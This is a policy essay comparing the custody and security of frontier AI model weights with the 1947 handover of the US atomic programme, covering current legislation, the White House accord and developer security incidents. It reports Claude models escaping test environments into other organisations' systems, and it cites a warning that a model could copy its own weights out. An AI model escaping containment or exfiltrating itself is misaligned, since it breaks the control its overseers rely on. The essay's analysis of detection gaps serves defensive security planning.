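The agency would probably also want to keep a copy for its own use. If the weights later appeared abroad, investigators would have to work out which holder had lost them. Small, harmless differences between the two copies could help trace the leak, unless the thief had altered the files.

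### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also depend on a model it does not control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

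On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company made this request on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

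The ruling did not give the government custody of anything, because this kind of designation excludes a supplier without transferring its property. But the majority's reasoning could strengthen the case for public custody. If a developer's power to change a model is a security risk, the government can avoid that model or hold a copy that the developer cannot change. If it held a copy, the government would have to guard the weights and might still need the developer's engineers to repair and update the model.

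### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The White House later listed xAI as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass human ability.

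Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for their frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
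- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Under the terms as Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

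The accord originally set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date.

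These dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Four weeks is also a short time to choose and vet people who may see a company's most sensitive systems.

The reports would go to the company's board, so the accord gives the government little direct knowledge of what the auditors find, although a company could choose to share it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. His role gives the intelligence agencies close ties to the developers but not custody of any model.

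### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which was yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | How it would control them |
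|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to shared custody. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

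The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. The companies would still hold the weights, but the government would have a say in how they develop their models.

Rep. Sara Jacobs said in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the bill would provide civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

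The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover a model that hacked a hospital during a test, but less clearly an attack on the same hospital by a foreign government that had stolen the weights, because that attack would be intended. A law on custody would have to deal with theft separately.

The other two bills leave the tests to independent organizations, which would keep government employees away from the models but raises the question of who pays the testers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) to report every year on whether these organizations were independent of the AI industry. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation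 per day and emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce.

A narrower bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Such an order could stop a model that its developer was running, but it would not affect a stolen copy running in another country.

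A clause in an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to public ownership than anything else in these proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which now runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the program would include classified testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models before release.

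The bill would also let the department request a model's code, training data and weights. The government could then hold a copy while the company kept its own, and each would have to guard its copy. The department would have to draw up options for overseeing superintelligent AI, and the bill names nationalization as one possibility, but Congress would still have to vote on any takeover. The bill has not become law.

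States have moved faster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer. But it requires them to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so they might never have to report a theft by a spy who copied a model and kept quiet.

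Congress now seems less likely to override these state laws than it did in the summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. None of the three major bills in December, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

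### Recent security failures at the developers

Anyone deciding whether to move models into or out of private custody needs to know how well companies protect them now. In two incidents that came to light in October 2026, the companies found no sign that anyone had accessed the weights, but both incidents exposed weaknesses elsewhere.

On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom authorities accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the device could still have recorded plans or unpublished methods, which a check of the computers holding the weights would not reveal.

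In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or conversations.

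The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its program for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Each has an interest in having its version believed. Even on Anthropic's account, the weights may have been well protected while the systems around them were not. Salary records and messages could help a foreign intelligence service choose which employees to bribe or deceive, and some of those employees may have access to the weights.

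Developers have also had trouble containing their models. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during tests. These incidents happened without anyone stealing a model, so a government agency that took custody of one would have to control the model's actions as well as guard its files, including when the agency ran its own tests.

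Chips are easier to count than copies of a file, but they can go missing too. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues write that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. A seller's count at delivery could not show where the chips went afterward, so someone would have to inspect the data centers again later to find out.

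### How well weights are protected against states

The October incidents are weak evidence about what a determined state could do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, is the best-known public standard. It identifies 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold weights and defines five levels of security. A developer at the highest level could stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concludes that protection against such attackers would take much more investment over several years.

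The study set a standard but did not grade named companies, so it does not show how secure any of them is in late 2026. The auditors that companies have promised to hire could help, but according to Mascellino, the accord's controls concern what models can do and do not cover protecting the weights from theft. Companies could still ask their auditors to test how well the weights are protected.

One useful test would be how quickly someone could copy a model out of the building. At ten gigabits a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at 100 megabits a second, the same theft would take almost two days, giving security staff far longer to notice. The cap would not stop an employee who could plug in a portable drive, so an auditor would have to check the machines and the people with access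 to them as well as the network.

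## Which lessons of 1947 apply to frontier AI

The troubles of the 1947 transfer suggest a warning for anyone who takes over a frontier AI model, whether a government agency or a company. It rests on four claims:

- A receiver that cannot list what it takes over cannot tell old losses from new ones.
- If it goes on trusting the people it inherits, it also keeps any spy among them.
- Vacant posts and divided authority slow its response to a breach.
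- Politicians concentrate on losses they can see and count, so worse ones may get less attention.

The atomic record supports some of these claims much better than others, and the claim about inventories needs revising for files, which a thief can copy.

### Telling old losses from new ones

The Commission took over the District's secret papers without a full list, so it could not tell which of the missing ones had disappeared under the Army. Anyone who took over a company's files without a full list would almost necessarily have the same problem.

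But a handover count is not always necessary or sufficient. The FBI could date the theft by the two Los Alamos sergeants without one, because a tip led to the men and they had left in March 1946. Even a perfect count would not have revealed Fuchs's spying, because his papers stayed in the files.

An AI developer might find an inventory easier than the Army did. The Manhattan District had millions of papers, while a company may have only a few copies of a model's weights, on machines that can automatically record who opens them. But the company could also have a stronger motive not to check for theft. If it was about to be sold, or to receive compensation for a takeover, discovering that a foreign government already had its best model might lower its price.

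### Why a copied file leaves no gap

The material balance works because a gram of uranium can be in only one place. If a thief takes 30 grams from a vault holding 1,000, the next count is 970 and the formula gives 30 grams missing.

Suppose a company has six listed copies of a model's weights, and an engineer copies one of them to a portable drive. At the next count, the company still finds six copies, so the formula gives zero. The company would not detect the theft by repeating the count, however often it did so.

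The count is still useful for finding stray copies. If a search of the company's machines turns up seven copies, the formula gives minus one, so somebody made a copy without listing it. Uranium accounts can show a surplus too. According to the General Accounting Office, inspectors at NUMEC, the private uranium plant in Pennsylvania, found in February 1964 that it had more uranium than it was accountable for under some contracts. They took this as a sign of poor sampling. A surplus copy of a model's weights would be more worrying, because nobody would have been guarding it.

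A thief has to read the weights to steal them, so a receiver can look for unexplained reads. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the company's servers load it from storage 40 times in a month. Storage should have sent out 80 terabytes. If the logs show 82, someone may have made an extra copy.

This check is also subject to measurement error. Loads fail halfway and restart, and if that normally adds five terabytes a month, an extra two will not stand out. A thief could take 20 gigabytes a day and have the whole two-terabyte model in 100 days. Someone could also wait for an authorized load and copy the weights from the server that received them, and the storage logs would still balance. A receiver would therefore need several kinds of record.

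| What to check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of known copies, against a search of the machines | A copy nobody had listed | A copy outside the company |
| Access logs | Who read the weights, and how much they read | Copying by someone who can edit the logs |
| Records of encryption keys | Who could have unlocked a stolen file | Theft from a server that had already unlocked the weights |
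| Records of outgoing traffic | A large transfer to an unknown address | A portable drive |

Changing the keys on the day of the transfer would protect the receiver's copies, but the old keys would still open any copy stolen before then. The receiver therefore needs to know who had the old keys and when.

The logs also have to go back far enough. Suppose an agency takes over a model on 1 January, the developer deletes its logs after 90 days, and the weights appear abroad in June. The agency can check for copying since early October. If it finds none, the theft may have happened earlier, or the logs may not have recorded it. The Commission was in much the same position with its papers. The remedy is easy, because the developer could stop deleting logs once a transfer became likely.

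None of these records covers what people remember, so they would not show that a departing researcher knows an unpublished training method.

### Inherited staff and inherited permissions

The carry-over clause would have let a spy whom the Army had trusted keep his access, but there is little evidence that this happened. The best-known Soviet agents had already left, and the closest case is Fuchs's brief return in November 1947 on a British clearance.

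The danger could be greater with AI. The Army had checked its people for security, though unevenly, while a company may have hired most of its engineers after an ordinary interview and a reference check. An agency that let those engineers keep their access would be relying on hiring decisions made without foreign spies in mind.

The agency could reduce the risk by investigating people in order of their access. If 60 of a developer's 5,000 employees can copy the weights, it could start with those 60 before the transfer. The Commission's first plan would have put off investigating the inherited employees, although they already had the secrets.

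Software also keeps its access when a project changes hands. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), considers a single government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. It warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its own weights out of the machines that hold them. Because the FBI cannot run a background check on a model, the organization taking over would do better to cancel the permissions of every program it inherits and restore only those it understands and needs.

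### Vacant posts and divided authority

The Commission had no permanent director of security until August 1947, and that spring the news of the Los Alamos theft took five weeks to get from the acting director to Lilienthal. In 1949, eighteen months after the Commission had filled the post, news of the missing uranium still took 42 days to get from Argonne to Washington. In both cases, people who knew of a loss could delay reporting it while they investigated. The record therefore supports the point about divided authority better than the one about empty posts.

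Vacancies did delay other decisions. Hewlett and Duncan report that in February 1947 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, wanted to warn the Senate that further delay in confirming the Commissioners might damage national security. Questions about international control of atomic energy were waiting for the Commissioners. Vandenberg feared that if the Senate rejected Lilienthal, many scientists would leave and the program would lose another year.

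Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an emergency channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, modeled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel would have greatly changed how the Argonne case was handled, because a thief might have needed days to get the bottle out of the country.

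Even quick reporting might be too slow to protect model weights, which a thief with a fast connection could copy in under half an hour. To stop the copying, someone on duty has to be able to cut the connection without asking anyone, and both sides have to agree who that is before the transfer of control. Quick reporting would still help after a theft, because intelligence agencies could look for the copy and other developers could check whether the same intruder had been in their systems.

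### What politicians look for

Congress's attention to a bottle of uranium in 1949 is weaker evidence than it looks that politicians prefer losses they can count, because the Joint Committee did not yet know about Fuchs and so was not choosing to ignore him. Better evidence is that Bernard Baruch warned about Soviet inside information in February 1947, yet the public attacks that summer were still mostly about papers, fences and suspected Communists.

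The suspected Communists are already a problem for the theory, because nobody can count a person's sympathies. On 7 March 1947, senators spent a long closed session trying to evaluate FBI reports on the Commission's staff. Senator Bricker was troubled enough to reconsider his vote, and he later opposed Lilienthal.

NUMEC is a stronger counterexample because it had far more uranium unaccounted for than Argonne had lost, and officials barely looked for a thief. Mattson reports in *The NUMEC Affair* that by early 1966 the Commission knew that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing from the plant and could not explain 93.8 kilograms of it. On 14 February its staff told the Commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal deliberate theft. That day the chairman wrote to the Joint Committee that an FBI inquiry was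 not warranted.

That June the FBI interviewed NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, about whether he should have registered as an agent of a foreign government. The agents did not ask him about the missing uranium, and the government never charged him.

Gilinsky, in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, considers it proved beyond reasonable doubt that Israel took the uranium, and criticizes the United States for failing to react. Mattson calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible. Either way, a large and measurable loss attracted less attention than Argonne's 289 grams. A serious investigation might have embarrassed the Commission and a friendly government, whereas Hickenlooper stood to gain from one in 1949.

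Politicians therefore seem to pursue losses that outsiders can see and that someone can use politically. In AI, chips are the easiest thing to count, and Congress has already asked questions about them. If a model were copied, politicians would have nothing to count, and both its old and new custodians might prefer not to mention it.

### The spies were there before the transfer

The main Soviet spies got into the program under the Army, so the handover cannot be blamed for the loss of the bomb's secrets. But the Commission still inherited a program whose main secrets had already been lost, and it could not have learned this from its files. An agency that took over an AI developer could also inherit earlier security breaches without knowing it.

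The wartime spying also does not prove that soldiers guard secrets worse than civilians do. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out that the Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and that its recruiters appealed to the good of the world more than to money. The Commission had an easier task in some respects, because many of the spies had gone home.

One Soviet official estimated that spies had supplied 10,000 typed pages, but Ord draws the broader lesson that a single fact could matter as much as a large set of documents. Soviet physicists had considered only even mixtures of uranium and a material such as graphite for a reactor, and had worked out that these would need enriched uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used ordinary uranium. The physicists reconsidered and almost immediately realized that they could space separate lumps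 of uranium through the graphite.

Ord concludes from such cases that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He argues that safety research therefore cannot wait until a developer is close to very powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it.

He concedes the main objection, that only the Soviets spied this well and that they had an extensive network and many sympathizers to recruit from. He still guesses that spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leaks as communism once did. His estimate is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because it comes from one technology and one unusually successful intelligence service.

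If Ord is right, moving a model between custodians may make little difference to how fast ideas leak, and protecting the weights would be the stronger reason for a transfer. Stolen weights would also save a thief more work than the bomb's design saved the Soviets. By Ord's figures, scientific work made up only 8 percent of the cost of the American bomb, while about two-thirds went into building plants, and the Soviets still had to build their own. Someone who steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it and needs only the chips to run it.

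A stolen model also loses its value sooner than a stolen bomb design. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier notes that frontier models depreciate within months, as newer ones appear. The bomb design that Fuchs passed on in 1945 was still valuable in 1949.

### Two arms of one government

The 1947 transfer is weak evidence about how a government takeover of a private AI developer would go. The government owned the plants and bombs both before and after the transfer, and most of the staff kept the same employer, whereas a takeover would change the owner and the employer at once.

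Two parts of one government could not agree on a list of secret papers, even though neither had money at stake. A company and an agency arguing over compensation would presumably cooperate less well, so the warning about cooperation may be stronger for AI. But counting a few copies of a file is easier than counting millions of papers, and a company could give the agency years of computer logs, which the Army had no equivalent of.

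The contractor changes at Hanford and Oak Ridge are a closer parallel in one respect, because one private company handed over to another. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in September 1946, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951). Carbide & Carbon replaced Tennessee Eastman in May 1947 at Y-12, an Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium-235. The government owned both plants throughout, so these changes most resemble an agency moving its own model from one contractor to another.

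Y-12 also shows that a handover can coincide with mass dismissals. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Tennessee Eastman letter on Y-12 reduction in force* reprints the company's notice to employees. On 26 December 1946, five days before the Commission took over, the government ordered Tennessee Eastman to cut back, and the company expected to dismiss about 250 people a day. On 2 January the local paper reported that more than 5,000 would lose their jobs, which would take about 20 working days at that rate.

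Neither change of contractor was among the security scandals of 1947 or 1949. That is mildly reassuring, although an unnoticed theft would not have caused a scandal either. If an agency cut an AI developer's staff during a takeover, people who knew unpublished methods would leave just when the agency's managers were least likely to know which accounts to close.

### The opening to private industry in 1954

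The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies take part in the peaceful use of atomic energy. The government still owned all the enriched uranium until Congress changed the law in 1964, but companies could hold and process it under license. This arrangement is the closest atomic precedent for giving a government-owned model to a company.

The Commission relied on the companies' financial interest to keep the uranium safe, and the General Accounting Office found that the Commission held them to looser standards than its own plants. In January 1966 headquarters told its field offices that they could tolerate errors at a company with financial responsibility for its material that they would not permit at a government plant, although the uranium would have been equally attractive to a thief at either.

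Official assessments of NUMEC's accounts changed from year to year. Officials found its controls inadequate in 1960, acceptable in 1961, extremely limited in 1962, commendable in 1963 and inadequate again in 1964. Between March 1961 and May 1962, the company did not count its stock. The auditors thought the Commission should have considered stronger measures, such as stationing an inspector at the plant.

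Making NUMEC pay for its losses did not protect the uranium, because the price did not reflect the danger. The Commission valued 61 kilograms missing from one contract at $736,600, or about $12,000 a kilogram. A government that wanted a bomb would have paid far more.

Financial responsibility could be an even weaker safeguard for model weights than for uranium. NUMEC had less uranium to sell after a loss, whereas a company could keep selling a model after a spy copied it. The company would have a strong reason to keep the weights from competitors, but less reason to spend heavily on stopping a foreign agency that might use them quietly. The government would have to set the security standard and send inspectors to check that companies met it.

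NUMEC shows that a regulator can know for years that a company keeps poor records and still be unable to say whether anyone has stolen anything. It was an extreme case, however, and one bad company does not show that the whole opening to industry was a mistake.

### What critics of the nuclear analogy get right

Several writers think comparisons between AI and nuclear technology mislead more than they help. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and scientists crossing a border, while little can stop a model from spreading once someone releases it. They also point out that private companies lead in AI. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

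AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce ingredient that a few countries can withhold. Chips come closest, but advanced chips have been smuggled into China, and better methods can partly make up for weaker hardware. It also argues that even an old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how good it is.

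These are strong objections to copying the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They matter less for the custody of one unreleased model, which may exist in only a few places even if the technology is widespread. But if anyone can download a slightly worse model, guarding the better one protects only a lead of perhaps a few months.

Model weights are more like the papers that Fuchs gave away than like uranium, to which the critics also compare them. The Americans discovered the loss of those papers only years later, from Soviet cables, so the atomic program offers a discouraging precedent for the theft of something that can be copied.

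Discovering a theft from its results could be harder still, because a stolen model would not leave radioactivity in the air as the first Soviet bomb did. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that governments may misjudge their rivals' progress in AI, as the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests. Even if a rival's AI suddenly improved, outsiders might not know whether it had stolen a model or trained a better one.

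*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It groups them under the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz's main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. A failed policy can serve as a warning, and working out why a nuclear method would not suit AI can itself be instructive.

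That defense of using 1947 is fair up to a point. Simple logic suggests that missing inventories would cause trouble in almost any handover. But the claims about politicians and vacant posts depend on how people behaved in one country during a few unusual years, so they need much more support than a single case can give. Hatz notes that other scholars of the early atomic years have raised the same problem.

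### Taking a model over and giving one back

The best security argument for a government takeover is that companies may be unable to resist foreign governments alone. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a well-resourced state from stealing weights, but also warns that a careless centralized project could do more harm than leaving AI with the companies. The government could help without taking custody of the weights, for example by sharing intelligence about spies or testing a company's defenses.

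A takeover would also raise a legal problem that the Commission did not have. The methods it inherited were already secret, and the 1946 Act kept them so. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat that law and its 1954 successor as a precedent for classifying AI research, but think the courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers algorithms but not weights. An agency might therefore find it easier to restrict access to a model's weights than to stop former researchers from publishing how they made it.

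The timing of a takeover also matters. Schneier proposes turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets. Like the District in 1946, a failing company would probably lose many of its best people before the takeover, and those who remained might know less about where everything was.

If a government gave a model back to a company, it would first need to remove secrets from the model, and removing them can reveal them. The Smyth report, the Army's public account of the bomb project, included one sentence about a problem that could shut down reactors. Officials cut the sentence from the next version. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important. Someone with an earlier copy of a model could similarly compare its answers with those of the cleaned version.

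Many models may never transfer fully between government and companies in either direction. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a government push for the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, to work with frontier AI companies, and warns that this makes any theft more damaging. If a laboratory and a company each held a copy of the same weights, neither could establish from its own logs alone that the weights had not been stolen. They would have to agree in advance to share their records after a suspected leak, including those that might show who was at fault.
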